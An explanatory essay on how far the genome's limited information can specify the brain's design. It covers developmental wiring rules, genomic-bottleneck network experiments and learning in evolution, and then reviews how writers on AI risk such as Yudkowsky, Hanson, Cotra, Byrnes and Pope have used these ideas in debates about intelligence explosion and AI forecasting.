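Worden's limit of 10 million bits is a tiny fraction of the information needed to list the brain's connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and that specifying every connection between them might take at least 10¹⁵ bits. (Naming one neuron out of 10 billion takes 33 bits, so a list with 3,000 connections per neuron would be about that long.) The genome can store only 6 billion bits, so it can't contain such a list, whichever speed limit is right.

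The genome of the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is large enough to list which of its 302 neurons connect. That table would take about 90,000 bits, and the genome can store about 200 million. Larger brains depend on developmental reuse, the use of the same genes, cell types and growth rules many times in building one body.

### Rules instead of lists

An animal starts as a single cell, and nearly all its cells inherit the same DNA. They become different because different genes are active in them. Short stretches of DNA act as switches that turn a gene's activity up or down when proteins attach to them. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) gives the classic example of a bacterium that activates its genes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Most switches are less clear-cut and change a gene's activity by degrees.

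Many of the proteins that operate these switches come from genes with switches of their own, so one change can set off a long series of others. The proteins also work in combination, so twenty of them, each present or absent, could distinguish about a million kinds of cell. The same protein can also have different effects in different parts of the embryo.

A cell's development must also depend on its position. Some cells release a molecule that becomes scarcer with distance, and other cells activate different genes according to how much of it reaches them. Ellerman (2021), in *Generative Mechanisms*, treats position as a code that the embryo supplies and the cell's machinery interprets. The genome needs to contain only the responses, and a set of three can divide a strip of thirty cells or thirty million.

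The human optic nerve shows how much information this can save. It has about a million fibres, which form an orderly map of the retina in the brain. Specifying an arbitrary pairing of a million fibres with a million targets would take about 18 million bits, nearly twice Worden's limit for the whole brain. But the fibres and their target cells both carry graded amounts of certain proteins on their surfaces, encoded by a small family of genes. Matching one gradient to the other produces the map, with later adjustment by nerve activity.

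Shuvaev and colleagues describe other wiring rules that work on any number of cells. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid, and other rules connect cells according to their surface markers. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted the cells of the adult human brain into 3,313 groups by gene activity. A table recording whether each group connects to each of the groups, including itself, would take about 11 million bits. If each group instead has some combination of 30 surface markers, and a small table records which markers stick together, the wiring rules take about 100,000 bits.

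| Way of stating the wiring | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Every connection in the cortex, one by one | 10¹⁵ |
| Yes or no for each pair of 3,313 cell groups | 11 million |
| 30 surface markers for each group | 100,000 |

The shorter forms leave out the information needed to produce the groups and put them in place. They also can't express most wiring diagrams. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeated modules can't directly encode specialised knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of fox odour. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the examples of mice that react to looming shapes, hatchling turtles that head for the sea and humans who recognise face-like patterns in the womb. Some of these abilities may need few bits. Researchers tested unborn babies with just three dots of light, and a turtle can find the sea by crawling towards the brighter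 horizon. Building a web presumably takes many more bits, but nobody knows how many.

### One more round of cell division

Most neurons in the cortex descend from founder cells, also called neural progenitors. At first each founder divides into two founders, so their number doubles with each round of division. Later they switch to producing neurons. The neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed in 1995 that small delays in this switch could explain much of the cortex's growth during evolution.

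Suppose an animal's cortex has 5 billion neurons, and a one-letter mutation gives the founders one extra round of doubling. If each founder then produces as many neurons as before, the cortex will have 10 billion. Suppose the larger cortex is useful, and selection takes the mutation from one copy in 20,000 to fixation. By Kimura's measure, this adds 14.3 bits, or one bit for every 350 million extra neurons. Listing the connections of those neurons would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

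A single genetic change can have this kind of effect. In 2002 Anjen Chenn and Christopher Walsh gave mice a more stable version of the protein β-catenin in their neural progenitors. More of these cells kept dividing, and the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice, grew large enough to fold. The human-only *NOTCH2NL* genes may have enlarged our cortex in a similar way.

In the example, the 14.3 bits specify only the extra round of division. The rules that produce the right types of neuron, guide their fibres and supply them with blood were already in place, and they work for any number of cells. The mutation doesn't change these rules, so it produces only more cortex of the same kind. Extra cortex uses energy and may not bring enough benefit to make up for it. The mouse experiment didn't show that the mice became more capable.

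### Copied and borrowed DNA

Selection chooses between variants that already exist, so fixing a copied gene can add the same 14.3 bits however long the gene is. A copy of 30,000 letters takes up 60,000 bits of storage. At a limit of one bit per generation, selection would need 60,000 generations to determine them all, but the limit allows it to add 14.3 bits in 15 generations.

Copying a stretch of DNA doesn't break the limit, because the copy contains almost nothing new. Anyone with the old genome could reconstruct the new one from three positions: where the copied stretch starts, where it ends and where the copy was inserted. Each position is one of about 3 billion, so specifying all three takes about 95 bits. The copy can become a different gene only through later mutations, and selection has to choose those separately, unless they spread by drift, as in constructive neutral evolution.

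Borrowed DNA is a harder case. The *Arc* gene, which mammals need for long-lasting memories, descends from a transposable element, and its protein still assembles into virus-like shells. The element brought hundreds of useful DNA letters, which selection had earlier shaped for spreading the element rather than for any function in the brain. Selection among the animals then only had to keep and adapt the element.

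The speed limit still applies to that choice, but it no longer limits how much design the brain contains, because some of the design came from selection on something else. Worden could treat such events as short-term exceptions, like the moles that regain their eyes, and they would matter little if they were rare. Nobody has worked out how much of the brain's innate design arose this way.

### The genomic bottleneck

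Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and one of Shuvaev's co-authors, calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the genomic bottleneck. With Alexei Koulakov and others, he used artificial neural networks to test whether wiring still works after being compressed to fit through such a bottleneck. These networks consist of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts each connection's strength, or weight.

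One of their networks had 636,010 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights, and learned to recognise handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Each unit had a ten-digit binary label, loosely modelled on surface markers. A much smaller "genomic" network calculated the weight of each connection from the labels of the two connected units.

The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the genomic network to generate a new large network and repeated the cycle 500 times. Finally, they tested the generated network without further training, using its performance as a stand-in for an animal's abilities at birth.

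| Task | Size of large network | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its accuracy fell to that level, so its performance depended on how the weights were arranged. They also compressed a network for playing the video game BeamRider 3,570-fold, and it still played almost as well as the trained original.

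At 322-fold compression, the genomic network has 1,973 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, they take about 63,000 bits. The full digit network takes 20 million bits when stored the same way, which is twice Worden's limit for the brain. But the full network was easy to compress because it had many more weights than the task needed. Shuvaev and colleagues note that other methods can remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss. Even the 3,570-fold compression is far short of the roughly 170,000-fold gap between the cortex's wiring and the genome's capacity.

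Larger networks might compress further. In this method, the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, because doubling the units adds one digit to each label. But a short genome can't produce every large network, because a genome of B bits can specify at most 2ᴮ different brains, however large they are.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) presents the bottleneck as an advantage, because compression should remove quirks of training and keep what matters for the task. The evidence is mixed. A network generated from the digit task learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. But a network generated from the photograph task learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that inherited all the original weights, although its genomic network was 92 times smaller. A simulated cheetah with compressed wiring ran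 normally, while uncompressed versions often tumbled or slid on their backs.

How far a network can be compressed also depends on its task. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that generated weights were simpler than directly trained ones on two tasks. The directly trained weights were harder to compress for one task than for the other.

These experiments show that short descriptions of working networks exist, but not that natural selection could find them, because the researchers used the trained weights to correct the genomic network directly. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on what they have learned. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a method closer to evolution. Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved the probabilities of connection between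 cell types and obtained networks that could control movement without training.

### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney propose a broader account of what the genome encodes. They reject the popular comparison with a blueprint because parts of the genome don't correspond to parts of the body. A recipe is closer, since the cook sets up the conditions and chemical reactions produce much of the result, but they find this comparison too vague to model mathematically.

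They instead compare the genome to the compressed layer of an autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns to produce new examples of something, such as pictures of horses. The first half of the network reduces each picture to a small set of numbers, called latent variables. The second half, the decoder, turns such numbers into a picture. In their analogy, evolution does the compressing over many generations, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

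The analogy fits some puzzling facts about heredity. Most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits, yet breeders can often change one trait without shifting the others. Similarly, in a network that generates faces, the same latent variables affect many features, but some combinations of them change a person's apparent age without adding glasses. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* calls organisms' tolerance of random changes to their DNA extraordinary, given how little information the genome contains. The analogy suggests an explanation, because a decoder that always works with noisy inputs has to produce an acceptable result even when those inputs vary slightly.

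Mitchell and Cheney don't claim that the genome is literally an autoencoder. Unlike an autoencoder, an embryo builds new decoders as it grows, because each new type of cell contains different proteins and responds to different parts of the DNA. Mitchell and Cheney explain how a small change in DNA can have large, coordinated effects, but they don't estimate how many bits the brain's design needs. Their account would be consistent with a design of 10 million bits or a billion.

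### What learning adds

The genome can also leave details for the animal to learn. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated this with a deliberately difficult problem. Each organism has twenty possible connections in its nervous system and benefits only if all twenty are set correctly. Each connection has its own gene with three versions. One sets the connection correctly, one sets it wrongly, and one leaves it as a switch the organism can set during its life.

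Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, describes the simulation of 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of their genes provided switches, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. Each organism tried random switch settings up to 1,000 times, stopping if it found the right network. The earlier it succeeded, the more likely it was to become a parent.

If every gene were right or wrong at random, an organism would have about a one-in-a-million chance of having the right network, and the simulation never solved the problem that way. With switches, about three organisms in the first generation have no wrong genes, and there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one finds the right settings. After about 20 generations, the wrong versions had disappeared. About 55% of the genes set their connection correctly, and the other 45% still provided switches.

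Specifying the right network takes 20 bits. The final frequencies contain about 11 bits of selected information relative to the starting ones, and each organism finds the remaining nine by trial and error. Selection pressure to add those nine is weak, because an organism needs only about 500 tries on average to set nine switches.

Learning also helped with the problem of parts that are useless alone. Mating broke up a perfect set of genes, but an organism with such a set still had more than one successful offspring on average, because its offspring could complete the network by learning.

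However, the simulation assumes that organisms can recognise success. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that the organisms searched at random and did not really learn. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the effect matters only if evolution has no series of small improvements to follow. Houghton got a similar result by letting groups of four organisms pool their useful genes, but warns that neither learning nor cooperation can make 5% of an eye useful.

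Learning may also speed up the evolution of innate skills. In *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, Stone (2007) simulated networks that stored twenty associations in the same set of weights. Learning ten of them could improve performance on the other ten, and the innate skill evolved faster in populations that benefited from this. But Stone notes that genetic change may not happen at all if learning has few enough drawbacks.

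Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues more generally that learning overcomes the limit on genetic information. To find the best of 1,024 genetic variants, and so gain the species ten bits, selection has to eliminate the other 1,023, whereas a brain can reject 1,023 wrong guesses without any animal dying. He shows that the standard equation for selection has the same form as equations for imitation, learning from rewards and updating beliefs.

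The genetic limit in his argument is a version of Eigen's error threshold, so it may not apply to species that reproduce sexually. But his main point still holds, because what an animal learns doesn't use up any of its genetic information.

Krakauer adds that learned behaviour can't be more complex than the reward signal that guides it. This limit is severe if the only signal is success or failure, but much looser for an animal that learns by predicting what it will see next, because its senses then supply the corrections. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. In one second, that is as much information as Worden allows for the brain's design in 500 million years. Most of it is repetitive and the brain soon discards it, but a childhood lasts several hundred million seconds, so even a tiny useful fraction could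 exceed Worden's figure.

An adult brain can therefore contain far more information than selection put there. The genome must still supply the learning rules, but these can be short if many connections share them. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) describes several attempts to compress learning rules in this way.

### The same design without a cell

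All these bit counts assume that something can interpret the bits. StyleGAN, an image generator from 2018, can turn 512 numbers into a realistic picture of a face, but only by passing them through a network with about 26 million weights. DNA likewise needs a cell, a body and an environment. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that this is true even for proteins, because a gene reliably produces a particular protein only under normal conditions.

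The mathematical theory of description length deals with the same problem. Write K_A(x) for the length of the shortest description of x in language A, and K_B(x) for its length in language B. Then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program, written in A, that interprets descriptions in B. This constant is the same for every x, but it can be very large. If B is DNA in a fertilised egg, the interpreter has to simulate an embryo.

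Part of that interpreter would be short, since a table that gives the amino acid or stop signal for each of the 64 DNA triplets takes only about 280 bits. The behaviour of the resulting proteins is much harder to describe. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the genome constrains the physics of molecules, cells and tissues but doesn't encode it, so an artificial version would need virtual physics. The basic laws may be short, but nobody can simulate an embryo from them. A workable approximation would need measurements of how thousands of kinds of molecule bind, move and react.

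The egg also starts with working machinery. The mother's genome encoded its proteins, so they add little to a description that already includes the genome. But cells can pass on some structure that isn't in their DNA. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn showed that the single-celled *Paramecium* can pass on reversed rows of surface hairs for hundreds of generations without genetic change.

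The rest of the genome is also part of the decoder. In the earlier example, 14.3 bits doubled the cortex only because thousands of other genes already built one. Anyone writing out the design elsewhere would have to include what those genes contribute, even if selection originally shaped them for other organs. This contribution is at most 750 megabytes, the capacity of the whole genome, and perhaps 50 to 83 megabytes if only the DNA under detectable selection matters. An adult brain also requires a suitable environment, including years of experience.

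Most of the cell's machinery may be irrelevant to someone who only wants to reproduce the brain's computation. Neurons have to repair their DNA, digest sugar and replace worn-out proteins, but a computer doing the same calculation wouldn't. A sodium channel, one of the proteins that produce nerve impulses, has about 2,000 amino acids, which take about 12,000 bits of DNA to encode. Yet in 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse of a squid well with four equations and about two dozen constants. In this respect, a design for the computation alone could be shorter than the genetic one.

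However, we don't know in advance which details can be left out. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. One description can serve every neuron of the same type, which reduces this problem.

Development is harder to leave out, because growing fibres, competition between cells and early nerve activity determine many details of the wiring that no gene specifies individually. A computer program that did the same job without an embryo would have to imitate these processes or replace them with other rules, which might be longer or shorter than the genes they replaced. A limit on selected bits therefore doesn't limit the length of such a program.

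## What have writers on AI risk drawn from the limit?

Yudkowsky wrote *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* in 2007 to compare natural selection with human engineers. The biologist Cynthia Kenyon had remarked at a dinner he attended that a graduate student can do some things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. Yudkowsky argued that copying errors limit how much design a species can keep, however long selection runs, so the accumulated work of 3.85 billion years of selection need not be far beyond human reach.

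His 25 megabytes, a figure he soon withdrew, covered the whole body. In the post, he didn't estimate the brain's share or claim that intelligence has a short description. His view that evolution is slow didn't depend on the calculation. When readers of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* raised MacKay's result in 2008, he replied that he had based his estimate on the history of life on Earth. That history shows how long evolution took to produce brains, but not how many bits they contain.

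### Is the brain simpler than Windows?

Yudkowsky took the further step in June 2011, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson about an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. According to Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky*, the motion was that those who move first in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions.

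Yudkowsky, who supported the motion, argued that the brain's innate design is small and that the brain must be simple compared with Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. His reasons were that at least 90% of the genome's 750 megabytes is junk and that it has only about 30,000 genes for the whole body. He used the slowness of evolution only for a narrower claim, that the 5 million years since our split from chimpanzees left no time for major changes to the brain's architecture.

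The comparison with Windows is reasonable in terms of size. By common estimates, Vista has about 50 million lines of code. At 30 characters a line, that would be 1.5 gigabytes, twice the capacity of the whole genome. But DNA and source code are different languages, and DNA needs a cell to interpret it.

Chris Hallquist replied to Yudkowsky in *Neuroscience Basics for LessWrongians* (2012). He accepted that a small genome limits the length of the genetic program, but argued that the brain need not be simple, because the environment also supplies information. He also doubted that a small program must contain deep insights. For example, programmers who had to shrink Windows might find ways to reuse its code, but most of these tricks would work only for Windows and wouldn't help anyone build a more powerful operating system.

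Some readers thought the first objection missed the point. A newborn's brain has received little information from outside but can already learn. If an AI could reach human ability after a childhood's worth of experience, its designers would only have to write the program it started with, since it would learn the rest.

Hallquist's second objection is harder to answer. A program can be short because it uses a few general principles or because it combines many special tricks compactly. Counting its bits can't distinguish the two cases.

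Hallquist suspected that the brain has many special tricks. Damage to one part of the temporal lobe can leave people able to describe an object in detail but unable to recognise it. Damage to Broca's area makes it hard to produce speech, while damage to Wernicke's area leaves speech fluent but often meaningless. These areas are in roughly the same places in different people, so he inferred that each has specialised innate wiring. A reader objected that when brain damage happens in childhood, other regions often take over the lost function. A region might therefore specialise because of its inputs and outputs, and learn the rest.

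Even if Hallquist is right, specialised wiring needn't take many bits. A standard map of the cortex has 52 numbered areas. If each needed its own 10,000-bit set of wiring rules, the total would be 520,000 bits. That is about 5% of Worden's limit for the brain, but an engineer might still have to discover 52 different designs.

### Insights and details

Hanson had made a similar point in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated the same subject on their shared blog. In a comment on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he warned that some systems are just a mass of details, and said that anyone who hopes for powerful insights should ask how many are needed and how often they occur. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. A limit on how much information selection can accumulate is relevant, at most,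 to whether such insights exist.

They mainly disagreed about how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture (its basic design) and how much from its content (what it has learned). Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together improve it a millionfold. Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* reports that Hanson then asked for evidence that such a series of insights exists, or that natural selection had ever produced one. In AI research, he had mostly seen variations on a few old architectures, in systems with too little content.

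Yudkowsky's best candidate for such evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a sceptic argues that the two species share 95% of their genomes and nearly all the selection that shaped their brains, so chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The other speaker suggests several reasons why a small difference might matter so much. Ability might jump once the last essential part is in place, or a slightly better learner might increase its advantage as it grows up by building on what it has already learned.

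The second possibility also fits Hanson's view, because most of the final difference would then consist of content. When a reader asked how the dialogue was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied that it was no more than that, and that the debate would have ended if the dialogue had proved anything.

### How much selection did humans need?

Yudkowsky developed the argument in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He says there are mathematical limits on the total selection within a species, but gives no figure in bits. He then considers whether selection could have concentrated on brains instead of increasing overall. If brains had been under a thousand times as much selection as before since *Homo erectus* appeared 1.8 million years ago, what selection added to human brains in that time might be comparable to all earlier brain evolution.

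Yudkowsky thinks selection on brains probably intensified, but he sees no matching transformation in their anatomy, since human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. His explanation is that many useful variants can spread at once, but only if they don't depend on one another. If variant B helps only animals that have variant A, A must become common before selection favours B. If variant C needs both, B must also become common first.

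By his formula, a variant with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. In the roughly 300,000 generations since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, selection could spread about 340 such variants one after another. This resembles Worden's picture of an innovation built in stages, but it also allows MacKay's many small improvements to spread at the same time.

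Yudkowsky takes the fossil record to suggest that brains improved at a steady or increasing pace, without needing ever more selection for each gain. He concludes that an AI able to improve its own design might keep getting large returns from doing so. In *New Report* (2013), he adds that brains grew because extra brain tissue became more worthwhile, presumably thanks to better rules for wiring it.

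The comparison of genomes supports the claim that humans added few bits, even if the one-bit limit is wrong. But we can't infer from this how much ability each bit added. Much of what separates us from chimpanzees is knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of generations, with little change to the brain. We also can't conclude from the growth in brain size that further improvements would be as easy. A mutation that gives the brain's founder cells one more round of division might have a large effect once, but a fourth or fifth extra round might produce a head too large to be born.

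The time evolution took to produce intelligence doesn't show how hard the problem was, because we could only observe a planet where intelligence did evolve, even if it almost never does. Yudkowsky gives the example of burglars who have five hours to pick five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Very few succeed, and those who do have typically spent about as long on the harder locks as on the easier ones.

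If intelligence required several very unlikely steps, we should expect them to be spread across Earth's history. Yudkowsky thinks the time between early hominids and modern humans is too short to contain such a step, but an earlier one, perhaps between spiders and lizards, could be hidden from us. He adds that a step hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. For example, evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times, because the intermediate stages are rarely useful.

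*Information Theory and FOOM* (Goetz 2009) argues that as evolution has added information, each new bit has contributed more to intelligence than the last. ("Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion.) Proteins consist of modules called domains, and about 64% of known domains evolved before complex cells appeared some 2 billion years ago. Since then, according to Goetz, evolution has added information more slowly while producing intelligence faster.

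He assumes that information i grows as the logarithm of time and intelligence as the exponential of time, so that

intelligence = e^(e^i).

Raising i from 1 to 2 then raises intelligence from about 15 to about 1,600. Goetz calls some of his assumptions irresponsible and says he hasn't done the mathematics to support these functions. He then supposes that an AI might draw conclusions from existing knowledge as efficiently as evolution turned genetic information into intelligence. He admits this assumption is a weak point.

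The argument also depends on counting domains, which measures the available parts but not how organisms use them. When a reader objected to this, Goetz answered that DNA devoted to regulation is a small fraction of the DNA that codes for proteins. In humans, there is probably more regulatory DNA than protein-coding DNA. Protein-coding sequences make up less than 2% of the genome, while the comparison of 240 mammals found that at least 10.7% is conserved. Goetz doesn't use the one-bit limit or conclude that the brain's design is small.

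### The genome anchor

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used genome size to help forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she combined several estimates of the computation needed to train such AI, each based on a different biological quantity.

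Ajeya Cotra's genome anchor is one estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI. She assumed that the AI would have about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. Running it would take about as much computation per second as the brain performs, and it would need long stretches of experience before each piece of feedback, much as feedback in natural selection comes from whole lives. She gave this anchor a 10% weight in her overall forecast.

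Cotra used the genome's storage capacity, 750 megabytes, which doesn't depend on any speed limit. She assumed that the amount of training data grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so replacing her figure with the 50 to 83 megabytes under detectable selection would cut the estimated computation by a factor of about 6 to 9. Using Worden's 1.25 megabytes for the brain would cut it by a factor of about 170.

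However, there is no obvious reason why one byte of DNA should correspond to one parameter. A parameter in a neural network usually sets the strength of one connection, whereas a stretch of DNA may affect billions of connections by influencing how an embryo grows. Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution, brains and engineers use computation so differently that knowing how much one of them needed is almost no help in estimating how much another would need.

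The genome anchor is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have built their most capable systems with hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the anchor's 750 million. A system of that size might still work if it were trained the way the anchor describes, with feedback only after long periods of experience, but nobody has trained one that way.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

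The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes what the brain's innate design might contain in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the cerebellum and several other regions, and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. He thinks it contains almost no useful knowledge at birth, though the genome supplies its learning rules and large-scale layout. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that produce drives, reflexes and reward signals.

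Byrnes bases this division on neuroscience, especially the similar structure of different areas of the cortex, not on a speed limit. But shared learning rules can be short, which would leave much of the genome's information for the steering subsystem. A general learning rule alone can't produce a fear of heights or an interest in faces.

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone discussed Byrnes's account and suggested that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the reward signals that evolution built into the brain. He pointed to surveys of brain cells that show more specialised types in the steering regions than in the learning regions. We would expect this if selection had put more of its bits into the steering regions, but the number of cell types doesn't measure the number of bits.

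On this view, the shortest part of the brain's design might produce general ability, while the longer part might determine what a person wants. Byrnes worries that researchers could reproduce the learning subsystem without the innate drives behind human kindness, and so build a capable system that cares about nothing that people care about. A compact design for intelligence would then make AI easier to build but no safer.

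Hallquist's evidence counts against the strongest version of this division. If the language areas have their own innate wiring, the cortex is less uniform than Byrnes supposes. But the two accounts may differ only in degree, because Byrnes allows the genome to give different regions different connections and learning rates.

### A narrow channel between generations

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution should not be compared with AI training, because inheritance can carry so little information. His *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) responds to a worry raised by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Human abilities suddenly went beyond anything that selection had shaped our ancestors to do, and Soares feared that an AI's abilities might similarly jump while its good behaviour failed to keep up.

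Pope replies that the human leap had a special cause. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit a genome, which selection changes very little in one generation. Once humans could pass on knowledge through language and imitation, they escaped this bottleneck, and their abilities grew quickly. AI developers already keep what their systems learn by copying the trained weights, so AI has no similar bottleneck to escape.

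His argument doesn't depend on the one-bit limit. A brain that kept only a billionth of what one retina sends it would gain more than a million useful bits in 25 years, whereas even the sexual population in MacKay's model gains only several thousand bits per generation.

But Pope's argument covers only one possible cause of a sudden leap, and he accepts that AI could still advance very quickly for other reasons, for example if AI systems began to do AI research. Some comparisons with evolution also don't depend on how much information passes between generations. One is that selection favoured reproduction, yet many people choose to have no children. How closely AI training resembles this case depends on what the feedback rewards and how it changes the system.

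### Short programs and large models

Inferring a short design for general intelligence from a small number of selected bits requires several assumptions. The number of selected bits must be small, which is doubtful for the whole brain but more secure for what human evolution added to it. Something equally short must be able to replace both the parts of the brain that arose by chance and the work that cells and embryos do. General ability must come mainly from the innate design, or from learning that the design makes possible in an ordinary environment.

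The last assumption is partly true of humans. People living 50,000 years ago probably had much the same innate design as we do, but they had no writing or algebra. A modern child can learn both in a few years because other people have already worked them out. So the innate design may be enough to make someone a capable learner, but many of the abilities we associate with human intelligence also require a lot of knowledge passed down by earlier people.

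A learning rule can be much smaller than what it produces, as current language models show. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, the code for training a small chatbot and talking to it. It has about 8,000 lines and takes up a third of a megabyte, roughly a quarter of Worden's limit for the brain. Kimi K2, a much more capable model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the same year, has about a trillion parameters. At eight bits each, they take up a terabyte, about 1,300 times the capacity of the human genome and 3 million times the size of nanochat's code. Moonshot's training code is surely longer than Karpathy's, but not millions of times longer.

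One reading is that this supports the idea of a compact learning rule. Nobody wrote the trillion numbers by hand. A fairly short program found them by repeatedly adjusting the model to predict text, and the result can write programs and solve mathematical problems. This makes it more plausible that 10 million bits could specify a system that learns to do many different things. (Nanochat's code also relies on a great deal of other software, which plays part of the role that the cell plays for DNA.)

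The other reading is that we can infer very little from the rule's length about what else is needed. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had almost the same architecture as GPT-2, from the year before, but it had more than 100 times as many parameters and was much better at learning new tasks from a few examples. The code for the two could have been nearly the same length. Nobody could have predicted from that length alone the difference in ability, or how much computing power and text it would take to produce it.

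These readings are compatible and bear on different parts of the original debate. The success of short training programs supports Yudkowsky's view that the program for a powerful mind could be small, while the size of the trained models favours Hanson's emphasis on content. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky listed ways people hoped to build AI without understanding it, such as buying as much computing power as the brain has and running the best available neural network algorithms on it. Today's language models came from something close to that approach, and researchers still understand little of what their weights do.

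However, language models are an imperfect test of how much the brain's innate design contributes, because they learn from text that people wrote. That text reflects human senses, drives and ways of dividing up the world, some of which are innate. A short program that learns well from such text might learn much less from a baby's experience.

Language models also need far more data than children do. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Innate design may account for some of this 150,000-fold difference by giving children a head start. But children also see, touch and act on the things that words describe, and their brains may use a better learning rule, which could be as short as the one we now use to train language models.
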